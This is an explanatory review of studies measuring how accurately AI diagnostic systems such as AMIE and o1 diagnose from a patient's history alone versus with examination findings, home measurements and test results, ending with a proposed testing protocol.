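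MIRA requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the physicians only 38.3%. Both gave the correct diagnosis far more often than that, so a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that someone did the checks needed to support it. The interviews were also easier than real ones, because the virtual patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors had written when they knew the diagnosis.

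A larger study also found that accurate diagnosis and thorough checking don't always go together. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) gave several models 10,000 hospital cases covering 19 conditions. All but the smallest model were right in 82% to 88% of cases. The models mostly made sensible requests. The best one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, requested an ECG or another heart or bowel study in 99.6% of heart attacks but in only 2–8% of abdominal and skin conditions. When the researchers let a smaller Gemini model reason for longer, it made about half as many requests and its accuracy rose from 82% to 84%. But the share of pancreatitis cases in which it obtained all the recommended kinds of blood test fell from 79% to 47%.

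These accuracy figures depend heavily on study design. Schwethelm and colleagues gave the models the list of 19 possible diagnoses and selected only patients whose records contained enough evidence. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed both aids. It used records of emergency patients with chest pain, did not filter them by diagnosis, and let the models name any condition. The best of ten open-weight models was right in about half of 400 cases. The models missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attack and pulmonary embolism.

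Two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, were evaluated on both tests. Each was right in about 84% of the cases with listed diagnoses. On the chest pain cases, they averaged 2.98 and 3.25 on a five-point scale where only 4 or 5 counts as correct. Using an app is more like the chest pain test, since nobody gives the app a short list of what they might have. Wu and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, which are stronger than these ten.

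Wu and colleagues also tested each model with no results and with the complete record, to separate choosing findings from interpreting them. When the models had to choose, most gained only two fifths to four fifths of the improvement that the complete record gave over no results. Some kept reordering a test after learning that no result existed. Others stopped too soon. In the heart attacks they missed, the models typically looked at only one of the three available troponin results. After a normal troponin result, they tended to rule out a heart problem and never ordered the scan that would have shown an embolism. Better choices would not have fixed every failure, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed with the complete record.

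Models often give a diagnosis too soon. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) revealed cases to models piece by piece, and found that most first answers came early and many of them were wrong. GPT-5-mini corrected some of its mistakes as more evidence arrived, but a user who has already closed the app won't see the correction.

### Findings a person can supply from home

All these systems had access to hospital results. A tool used at home can only request findings from the user, but the user can obtain some of them without a clinic. The main difficulty is that the tool cannot observe how the user took the measurement.

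Blood pressure is the best finding to request, because hypertension is diagnosed from the reading itself. The reading still depends on technique, however. Ishigami and colleagues (2023) measured people with cuffs of different sizes and found that a regular cuff overstated the upper reading by almost 20 mm Hg in those who needed an extra-large one, which is enough to make normal pressure look like hypertension. The tool should ask about cuff size and whether the user rested beforehand, and average readings from several days.

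A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood. A low reading can mean that someone with a cough needs same-day care. A normal reading is only partly reassuring, because many people with pneumonia have normal oxygen and the device makes larger errors on dark skin. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeters with blood samples in hospital patients whose readings were between 92% and 96%. The true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients' measurements and 3.6% of the White patients'. Cold fingers and nail varnish also cause errors.

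A positive home swab for infection is also more informative than a negative one. In a Cochrane review by Dinnes and colleagues (2022), rapid COVID-19 tests detected 73% of infections in people with symptoms, with a specificity above 99%. Staff rather than patients took many of the swabs in those studies.

It is easy to overrate what watches detect because they collect data without any effort from the user. Apple's validation of its hypertension alert found a sensitivity of about 41% and a specificity of about 92%. If a user's chance of hypertension is 30%, an alert raises it to roughly 70%, but no alert lowers it only to about 21%. An alert is therefore a good reason to buy a blood pressure cuff, but the lack of an alert is not a good reason to decide against buying one. A watch's ECG can detect an irregular heart rhythm but cannot exclude a heart attack. The Fitbit study's link between respiratory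 diagnoses and heart rate held only for groups, not for individuals.

Photographs help most with skin conditions, but even experts often fail to identify a disease from a picture alone. Groh and colleagues (2024) showed hundreds of doctors single images of skin disease without any history. Dermatologists identified 38% correctly and primary care physicians 19%, and both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin. A symptom-only tool already has the history, so a photograph should add a good deal, though it cannot show whether a lump is hard or a rash is warm.

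Uploaded laboratory results are often the most informative findings, provided that the tool has the date, the units and the laboratory's normal range. A normal troponin from last week is no evidence about today's chest pain. A tool can also use results badly, as ChatGPT Health's errors with diabetic ketoacidosis showed.

Saab and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that could use several of these sources in one consultation. Their version of Google's AMIE, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviewed patient actors by text and could examine skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents. Nineteen primary care physicians held the same kind of consultation. AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its first three in 80% of cases, and the physicians did so in 68%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that text chat excluded body language and physical examination. Both AMIE and the physicians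 had access to the images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the images contributed. Patient actors also have a usable picture ready, while someone at home may send a blurred one or have no ECG.

The table lists what a tool should record alongside each home finding, and what remains unknown even when the user has done everything properly.

| Home finding | Ask for | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
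| Blood pressure | Cuff size, rest, readings from several days | The cause, and any damage to the heart or kidneys |
| Pulse oximeter | Warm finger, no varnish, a steady reading at rest | How the lungs sound, and whether pneumonia is present |
| COVID-19 swab | Days since symptoms began, repeat test if negative | Which other infection it could be |
| Watch | Which alert, and whether the user had symptoms | Whether the heart muscle is short of blood |
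| Skin photograph | Good light, one close and one distant view | Texture, warmth and what a tissue sample would show |
| Uploaded results | Date, units, normal range, reason for the test | Anything that has changed since the test |

### Stating what nobody has checked

After it has chosen a finding, the tool has to tell the user about it. Take the 47-year-old with a cough and fever who has no danger signs. A typical poor answer would be: "This sounds like acute bronchitis, which usually clears by itself. This is not medical advice." The first sentence may well be right. The second doesn't tell the patient what is uncertain or what to do about it. A better answer would be:

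"Bronchitis is the most likely cause, but pneumonia is possible. Nobody has listened to your chest, measured your oxygen or taken an X-ray, and your answers can't replace those checks. You should have a clinician examine you within the next day and, if you own a pulse oximeter, take a reading now. You should call an ambulance if you struggle to breathe, you become confused or your lips turn blue."

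This version includes the serious alternative, the missing checks, and which check to get and when. It also explains that the tool's confidence is based only on the user's answers. If the user returns with an oxygen reading, the tool should revise its answer and state what remains unchecked. British guidance for people with COVID-19 at home advised going to hospital at 92% or below and seeking advice at 93% or 94%. A tool could use similar limits for a cough, allowing for the device's errors. At 97%, it should write, "Your oxygen is normal, which is reassuring, but people with pneumonia can have normal oxygen," and still advise an examination.

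Unless the tool is well calibrated, it should say "likely" or "possible" rather than give a percentage, which would imply too much precision. It should also keep the list of missing checks short. For this patient, it need not mention that the thyroid is untested, because the result would not change the next step.

Chatbots now rarely include even a general warning. Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that said the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to just under 1% for the 2025 models. The study counted only these standard disclaimers, so an answer that told the user to get an X-ray because symptoms can't exclude pneumonia would have counted as having none. The old disclaimers probably did little, since people learn to skip a sentence they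 see repeatedly. But they were still a reminder, and the study gives no evidence that specific statements have replaced them.

Users are unlikely to be cautious without prompting. Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from an AI, and had physicians judge the AI's answers for accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they would follow them. Participants were reading answers to other people's questions, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who is ill. Still, fluent answers gave them few clues to errors, and a list of missing checks would at least show readers where an answer might be wrong.

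### How the FDA treats these tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals who can review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's January 2026 guidance interprets this exemption more broadly but still does not extend it to software for patients or caregivers. A tool that gives a diagnosis directly to a patient can therefore still count as a device.

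Under a separate policy for low-risk software, the FDA does not intend to enforce its medical device rules against programs that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. Software that analyses an ECG or a photograph of a mole to detect disease is much more likely to need FDA review, so adding findings collected at home can change a symptom checker's legal position as well as its accuracy.

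General chatbots are harder to classify because the rules depend largely on what the maker intends the product to do. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's health features are not meant for diagnosis or treatment, although many people use chatbots for diagnosis.

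## Measuring what the missing findings cost an AI

To measure how much accuracy a model loses without objective findings, a developer can test it on cases with known diagnoses. The developer first gives the model only the history from each case and asks for a ranked list of conditions, then adds the examination findings, laboratory results and scans, one kind at a time, and asks again after each addition. Because the model and the patients stay the same, a change in accuracy comes from the added information, apart from some random variation in the model's answers.

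The rise from the first score to the last measures how much accuracy the model loses when findings are missing. It can understate that loss, because new information sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly from the history alone and 80 with all the findings. It may have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 30 and made 10. In the second case, the model depends more on objective findings than the 20-point rise suggests, and it also misreads some of them.

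### From the history to the full case

In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, Fukuzawa (2024) ran a two-stage version with ChatGPT (GPT-4), using 30 short written cases from a set that *The BMJ* published in 2015 for testing symptom checkers. ChatGPT's most likely diagnosis was right in 23 cases (77%) from the history alone and in 28 (93%) when it also had the examination findings and test results. The first figure is close to the one in the old saying about doctors, and Fukuzawa concludes that the history remains crucial when an AI makes the diagnosis.

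With the extra findings, the AI corrected five answers and got no new ones wrong, but thirty cases are too few to estimate precisely how much accuracy it loses without them. Even if the findings made no real difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about one time in 16.

Some of those five errors also came from incomplete histories. The appendicitis case didn't mention whether the pain had moved, the meningitis case listed only headache and fever, and the ear infection case included no ear symptoms. A tool that asked questions might have obtained some of these details without an examination, so part of the 17-point loss is due to the incomplete histories.

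The choice of cases and the marking also affect the result. Fukuzawa left out 12 of the original cases because they contained no examination findings or test results. Those cases had no findings to add, so including them would have lowered the measured effect of missing findings to 12 points. The physicians who marked the answers accepted acute sinusitis when the correct diagnosis was a viral infection of the upper airways, but did not accept an upper airway infection when it was acute pharyngitis (a sore throat). With 30 cases, two such decisions change the score by almost seven points.

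Bhasuran, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary analysis of the impact of lab results*, tested five models, including GPT-4, on 50 cases from published case reports, with and without laboratory results. Including the results raised accuracy by up to 30%. Journals tend to publish case reports of unusual patients, so the benefit for ordinary patients may be smaller.

Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, found that missing test results lowered accuracy far more on complex cases than on common ones. They used 60 common cases, which hospital residents wrote for the study, and 104 complex cases based on real patients. The first stage already included vital signs and a physical examination. On the common cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 98.3% of the time at that stage and 100% of the time with basic blood tests and scans.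 On the complex cases, Claude 3 Opus rose from 42.2% to 54.5% with basic tests and to 78.4% with specialised ones, a total gain of 36 percentage points.

Real patients tend to be harder to diagnose than short written cases. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), two language models given no laboratory results listed the right diagnosis for only 42% and 39% of 36 real patients. An older kind of diagnostic program listed it for 56%, but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

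A tester can also start from the full case and remove one kind of information. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using cases from medical exams and a journal's picture quiz. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without scans, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

These results don't show that symptoms matter less than half as much as blood tests. When the researchers removed the symptoms, they kept the test results, and doctors usually choose tests because of the symptoms. A troponin result suggests that someone suspected a heart attack, even in a record that never mentions chest pain. Removing one kind of information measures only what it adds to all the others, whereas a symptom-only tool lacks the examination, laboratory results and scans together. Adding up those three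 losses doesn't give the total, because findings overlap. If both crackles and an X-ray point to pneumonia, losing one may not affect the diagnosis while the other remains.

All these studies score every stage against the final diagnosis. In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead had medical reviewers write or revise a list of what a doctor should suspect at each stage of an exam-style case, and scored models against those lists. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model omits a listed condition or adds an unlisted one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47 at the stage containing only what the patient reports and 0.57 from the third stage onwards. The smaller o3-mini scored 0.66 and 0.76 at the same points.

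This method compares a model's answer at each stage with what the reviewers wrote for that stage, so it doesn't measure how much diagnostic accuracy is lost when findings are missing. If the reviewers wrote only "respiratory disorder" for an early stage, a model that named COPD was too specific, even if COPD later proved correct. A low early score therefore means that the model reasoned badly from the history or disagreed with the reviewers about how much the history could support.

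### Emergency patients at three stages

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes a staged test on the real records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed up to five diagnoses from the record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how soon the patient needs a doctor; the emergency physician's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians, who did not know who had written each list, marked a list correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

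| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At admission, o1 diagnosed 11 more patients correctly than it had at triage, while the two physicians diagnosed 18 and 15 more. The lack of information at triage therefore reduced the model's accuracy less than the physicians'. The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

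o1's 67.1% came from triage records that held more than a history, so it doesn't measure diagnosis from symptoms alone. According to the 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the records included the first vital signs, a nurse's note, an urgency score, how the patient had arrived and a presumptive diagnosis. A high temperature or low blood pressure can change which conditions are plausible, and a presumptive diagnosis gives the model a candidate to start from. The paper doesn't report how o1 would have done without this additional information.

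The second stage added a fuller history taken by a doctor, along with the examination, laboratory results, scan reports and the doctor's own reasoning. The third included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. It is therefore unclear how much of the 14.5-point rise came from the tests, how much from a better history and how much from opinions that doctors had already written down.

The sample also included only patients ill enough to be admitted, so it left out people the department sent home with heartburn or a strained muscle. The reference standard was fairly strong because two physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits. The same two physicians then scored the lists, but they initially agreed on the score for only 54% of them.

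In a separate experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the opening information from teaching cases and measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on its list. The median was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the physicians. The evidence that o1 is more accurate early on therefore doesn't show that it is safer.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that language models have surpassed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning and that trials in real care are urgently needed. Google has begun such trials with AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues call their emergency experiment a proof of concept, because decisions in an emergency department are often about urgency and immediate treatment rather than the name of the disease. Adam Rodman, a member of Brodeur's team, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical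 Decision-Making?*, that the result is evidence that the models' performance holds up with real clinical data, but not that using them improves care. He thinks models are good at taking a history and using information that a physician has gathered, but poor at the rest of the investigation.

### What an 80% failure rate means

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, appears to show the opposite. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. The cases moved from symptoms to examination and laboratory results. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports in its statement *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more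 than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper itself states only that failure rates "often" exceeded 80%.

The model had to select all the options that applied, and any answer that missed a correct option or included a wrong one counted as a failure. Suppose the answer key for a patient with cough and fever contains bronchitis, influenza, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. If the patient has pneumonia, a model that names only the first three still fails the question, but the same answer would be a success under top-5 accuracy.

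Marking of this kind gives a high failure rate even to a model with fairly good judgement. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself eight times), a failure rate of 83%. The example is invented and assumes that the errors are independent, but any question with several correct options has the same problem.

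The summary score in the paper shows that the models did much better when they could earn partial credit. Rao and colleagues call it PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, management and other reasoning) on five evenly spaced axes, join the points into a pentagon, and divide its area by that of a perfect model's pentagon. If the accuracies around the plot are a, b, c, d and e, this amounts to:

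PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.78. If its accuracy on differential diagnosis had been 20%, it could not have scored above 0.68, even with perfect marks in the other four areas. The accuracies in the formula must therefore include partial credit. Across all the models, scores were about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. If the models scored a little over 90% on final diagnosis, they scored roughly 70% on differential diagnosis.

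PrIME-LLM scores also need careful reading because the formula multiplies accuracies, so a model that is right 88% of the time in every area scores only 0.77. Rao and colleagues designed the score to reward balanced performance, but the penalty for imbalance is small. A model with 90% accuracy in four areas and 50% in the fifth scores 0.67, the same as one with 82% in all five. The score ranked the 21 models almost exactly as plain accuracy did.

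The two April papers are therefore compatible. Brodeur and colleagues counted how often the list included the right diagnosis, while Rao and colleagues counted how often the whole list matched an answer key. The stricter count detects a real fault that top-5 accuracy misses, since a list can include the right diagnosis and still omit a dangerous alternative that someone should check.

However, missing findings don't explain the whole gap between an 80% failure rate early on and a 10% failure rate at the end. A question about the differential has several right answers, while one about the final diagnosis normally has only one, so the differential question would be harder even if the model had the full case from the start.

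Rao and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are not ready for unsupervised use with patients, and that they are most responsibly used for tasks with little uncertainty, under a clinician's supervision. They also argue that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their experiment can't support that comparison, because no clinicians answered the questions. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate how well the same models would perform for users.

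### How staged tests mislead

The hand-picked details in written cases help a model, and the format may help too. *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* (2024), which used 150 radiology quiz cases, reports that models were more accurate when the prompt identified the case as a quiz. A rare disease is a sensible guess in a quiz, but usually not for someone who types "tired all the time" into a phone. Written cases make the history look more informative than it is, so the missing findings seem to matter less.

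Memorised cases have a similar effect. If the training data included a case and its answer, the model may be able to produce the diagnosis from the opening lines, which raises the score most at the stage with the least information. The *BMJ* cases had been public for eight years when Fukuzawa used them, and the *MSD Manual* cases are public too. Brodeur and colleagues looked for this effect in 143 published cases. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases that appeared before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Dinc and colleagues reduced the risk by writing new cases.

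Histories often contain findings that no patient could have reported, as the Boston triage records do. Even the mention of a test can be a clue to the diagnosis. "The doctor ordered a lumbar puncture" suggests meningitis even if the result is missing. Choi and colleagues point out that later tests in exam-style cases reflect what doctors suspected earlier.

Researchers also prefer cases with a definite answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) excluded hospital patients who lacked an essential test, such as those with suspected pneumonia and no chest X-ray. This makes the reference standard more reliable, but it removes patients whom doctors treated on a presumptive diagnosis, who are common outside hospital. Testing probably gave an answer in the remaining cases, so they may exaggerate how much it would help other patients. This error works in the opposite direction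 to the first two, but they may not cancel out.

### A protocol for a current model

Most of the models in these studies are old. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna, on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They split each case into a script of what the patient could report and a separate file of examination and test results. GPT-6 Luna gave a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 83.9% of cases when given both parts, but in only 47.4% when it had to question a simulated patient and request each result.

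That fall measures how well the model gathers information, because the same findings were available on request. Measuring the effect of having no findings at all would require a score from the patient's script alone. A history-only test needs the same split of cases that Ravenda and colleagues used, and a tester can extend it to the stages below.

| Stage | What to add | What to keep out |
| --- | --- | --- |
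| History | Age, sex, symptoms and their timing, past illnesses, medicines, family and social circumstances | New measurements, a nurse's or doctor's suspicions, the names of tests ordered |
| Examination | Vital signs, and what the clinician saw, heard and felt | Conclusions such as "signs of pneumonia" |
| Laboratory | Values with their units and normal ranges | Results that name the disease |
| Imaging | The images, or a plain description of them | The radiologist's diagnosis |
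| Decisive results | Tissue samples, cultures, genetic tests | The final diagnosis |

The last stage is separate because a biopsy report can contain the diagnosis. For the same reason, *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026) withholds such results until the model has reviewed the images.

1. Collect about 200 recent, unpublished cases from the kind of people who will use the tool. Include trivial illnesses and patients who never received a firm diagnosis, and report that last group separately. Have two clinicians set each reference diagnosis from the full record and later follow-up.

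2. Start a new conversation for every stage. When Choi and colleagues made o3-mini continue from its own earlier answers, its overall score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it never recovered in any of the 275 cases where it had gone wrong. A test run in one long conversation would mix that problem with the cost of missing findings.

3. Use the same prompt throughout. Ask for five ranked conditions and a level of urgency, and don't mention a test or a quiz. Turn off web search if any case has been published, keep the other settings as users will have them, and run each stage three times.

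4. Write the marking rules before seeing any answers, and hide the stage from the markers. The rules can change the result greatly. GPT-6 Luna's 47.4% in conversation falls to 27.6% if only fully correct diagnoses count.

5. Report top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and undertriage at every stage, with the number of answers that each addition corrected and the number it spoiled. If the full findings corrected 40 of 200 answers and spoiled eight, the cost would be 16 points, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

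6. Add single findings directly to the history as well. The value of a finding depends on what the model already has, so an oxygen reading may help a great deal after the history and hardly at all after an X-ray. For a tool that people use at home, the history plus one home measurement is the more useful comparison.

7. Repeat the history stage with real users who describe their own symptoms. The difference from the written histories shows how much the tool loses in the conversation, which no laboratory test will recover.

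A tester should run at least two strong models to separate poor reasoning from missing information. If one model does much better than another on the same histories, the weaker one reasoned poorly. If several strong models score about the same and all improve when given the blood results, they are probably close to the highest accuracy those histories allow. In that case, advising users to get the blood test would help them more than spending money on a better model.

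## Comparing a symptom-only tool with clinicians who had more data

A report that an AI diagnoses as well as a doctor is hard to interpret without knowing what information each had. If both read only the same typed answers, equal scores mean they reasoned equally well from them. If the doctor also examined the patient and read years of medical records, equal scores could mean that the AI made better use of the patient's answers, or that the examination and records added little for those patients.

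Researchers have compared the two in three main ways.

| What each side has | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both have only the history | Which of them reasons better from a patient's account | How the clinician would do after an examination and tests |
| The AI has the history, and the clinician has everything | How a symptom-only tool compares with ordinary care | Whether the result reflects skill or information |
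| Both have findings that a clinician collected | Whether the AI can interpret those findings | How the AI would do when nobody has examined the patient |

Someone choosing between an app and a clinic needs the comparison in the middle row. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it adds together two separate quantities:

Clinician's overall lead = what the extra findings add for the clinician + clinician's lead from the history alone

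Suppose an AI with only the history and a clinician with full data each diagnose 75 of 100 patients correctly. If the clinician would have diagnosed only 60 correctly from the history alone, the extra data added 15 correct diagnoses, and the AI was 15 diagnoses better at using the history. If the clinician would have reached 75 from the history alone, the extra data added nothing, and the two were equally good at using the history. A study that measures only the two scores of 75 can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show how much the extra data mattered.

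### When neither side has more than the history

Early symptom checkers were less accurate than doctors who had no extra data. Semigran, Linder and colleagues ran 45 written cases through 23 symptom checkers in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), and the checkers put the right diagnosis first 34% of the time. Semigran's team then gave the cases to 234 physicians in *Comparison of Physician and Computer Diagnostic Accuracy* (2016). The physicians put the right diagnosis first 72% of the time and in the top three 84% of the time, compared with 51% in the top three for the symptom checkers. The physicians saw the medical history but no examination findings or test results, so their higher accuracy did not come from having better information about the patient.

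The physicians' lead may be partly due to the format, because a physician could read the whole case and type any diagnosis, while a symptom checker accepts only the symptoms on its menus. But the lead was largest for serious and uncommon conditions, where a weak tool does the most harm. ChatGPT scored 77% on 30 cases from the same set in Fukuzawa's experiment, so language models have probably caught up with the physicians since then.

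A doctor reading a written case also can't ask questions, as in the Fitbit study's comparison with family physicians. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), doctors could. Patient actors played 159 cases, and for each case they consulted both Google's interviewing system, AMIE, and one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists who reviewed the consultations also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of quality.

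AMIE did about as well when it worked from the physicians' conversations as from its own, so its lead probably came from interpreting the answers rather than from asking better questions. But every consultation took place by text chat, which few physicians use to make a diagnosis. They couldn't see, hear or examine the patient, and the format may have slowed them down. The study is therefore good evidence of how AMIE compares with a doctor working by text chat, but not of how it compares with the same doctor in a consulting room.

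### When the AI gets a clinician's findings

In the Boston emergency study, OpenAI's o1 outperformed two physicians at triage when both sides had the same records. Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors could likewise request any test result in the case file. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the Microsoft comparison has passed peer review.

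Both studies are relevant to a hospital that wants a second opinion on a patient its staff have already examined, but their results don't carry over to a symptom-only tool. Physicians given the same file as the AI also can't examine the patient themselves. When they read that someone is "in mild distress", they have to accept another person's judgement of something they would normally see.

### An AI interview followed by a video visit

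At Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care service in California, an AI interviewed patients by chat before a physician saw them by video. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), experienced physicians reviewed 461 of these visits and rated the AI's initial recommendations and the treating physician's final ones. The recommendations covered diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' in 67%. They preferred the AI's in 21% of visits and the physician's in 11%, and rated the two equally in the rest.

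The physicians could read the AI's interview and ask more questions, so the AI's advantage did not come from having more information. It may partly reflect how the reviewers judged care, since a system built to follow treatment guidelines will do well when reviewers use those guidelines to define good care. The physicians did better at some tasks that relied on information missing from the interview, such as judging what they saw on video and dealing with accounts that changed during the visit.

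Several features of the study favoured the AI. It included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation, whereas the physicians had to treat everyone. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. They also judged whether each recommendation was sensible given the record, rather than whether the diagnosis proved correct. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, and doctors often treat several of these from the history alone. Nobody knows how many of the physicians had read the AI's recommendations before making their own, which could have favoured either side.

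### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE on real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, adults who had booked an urgent appointment for a new problem chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen.

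AMIE chose its questions based on the conditions it was considering and the information it still lacked. Before offering diagnoses, it summarised the history and invited corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment, and the clinic sent the transcript, a summary and the list to the clinician. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and chose a final diagnosis.

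Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended the appointment. AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 55 of the 98 (56%). The right diagnosis was in its top three for 73 patients (74.5%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%), with no further gain from extending the list to ten. For 80 of the 88, the list included the exact diagnosis, and for the other eight it included something very close. The figures mix two models, both now old, because the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through.

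AMIE's stated confidence did not indicate which cases it had right, because it rose during the conversation whether or not the top-ranked diagnosis was correct. In conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first, AMIE's list was already more accurate after the opening exchange than in the others, and it improved with further questions. In the other conversations, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

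To compare AMIE with the clinicians, the researchers took each clinician's list of possible diagnoses and plan from the patient's record. AMIE had also written a plan, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Three physicians reviewed each pair without being told which was AMIE's, and the middle score counted. The table shows how many of the 98 received the top mark. The p-value, adjusted because the researchers tested five questions, is the chance of a difference at least this large if AMIE and the clinicians were equal.

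| What the reviewers rated | AMIE | Clinicians | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |

When the reviewers compared the two lists side by side, they rated them equal for 67 patients, preferred the clinician's for 18 and preferred AMIE's for 13. For the plans, they preferred the clinician's for 26 patients and AMIE's for 25, but the clinicians' plans were clearly easier to carry out and better value for money.

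AMIE usually wrote the longer list, so the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one to stop reviewers guessing which was AMIE's. This probably removed some of AMIE's correct answers. If every clinician had written only two diagnoses, AMIE would have lost 20 of its 88 correct answers. The cut also hid any implausible conditions further down the list, which could worry a patient or lead to needless tests. The researchers used a language model to rewrite every plan as two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, which may have made good and bad plans look more alike.

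The attempt to hide the source from reviewers worked only partly. Brodeur and colleagues report that reviewers guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases and made no guess in 16%, so about 70% of their guesses were right. Reviewers who favoured or distrusted AI could have let that influence their scores.

### Safety under supervision

The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3% (three divided by the number of conversations). The preprint, which appeared in March 2026, describes three occasions when supervisors added something. One supervisor asked about symptoms to exclude an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

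The version of the study that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 has the same 98 patients and accuracy figures but reports more of these interventions. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one conversation in which AMIE made something up and five that needed clinical information added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations in total. According to Hits Radio, a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

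In the *Lancet* version, the researchers write that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, made a similar point in comments to Hits Radio. A doctor watched every conversation and spoke to the patient afterwards, so the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without that supervision.

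Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients in the AMIE study needed emergency care, and the study excluded anyone known to be pregnant or seeking help for a mental health problem. It therefore didn't test whether AMIE would recognise most of the emergencies that can be hard to detect from symptoms. Not every exclusion made AMIE's task easier, though, since the Fitbit agent did best on mental health.

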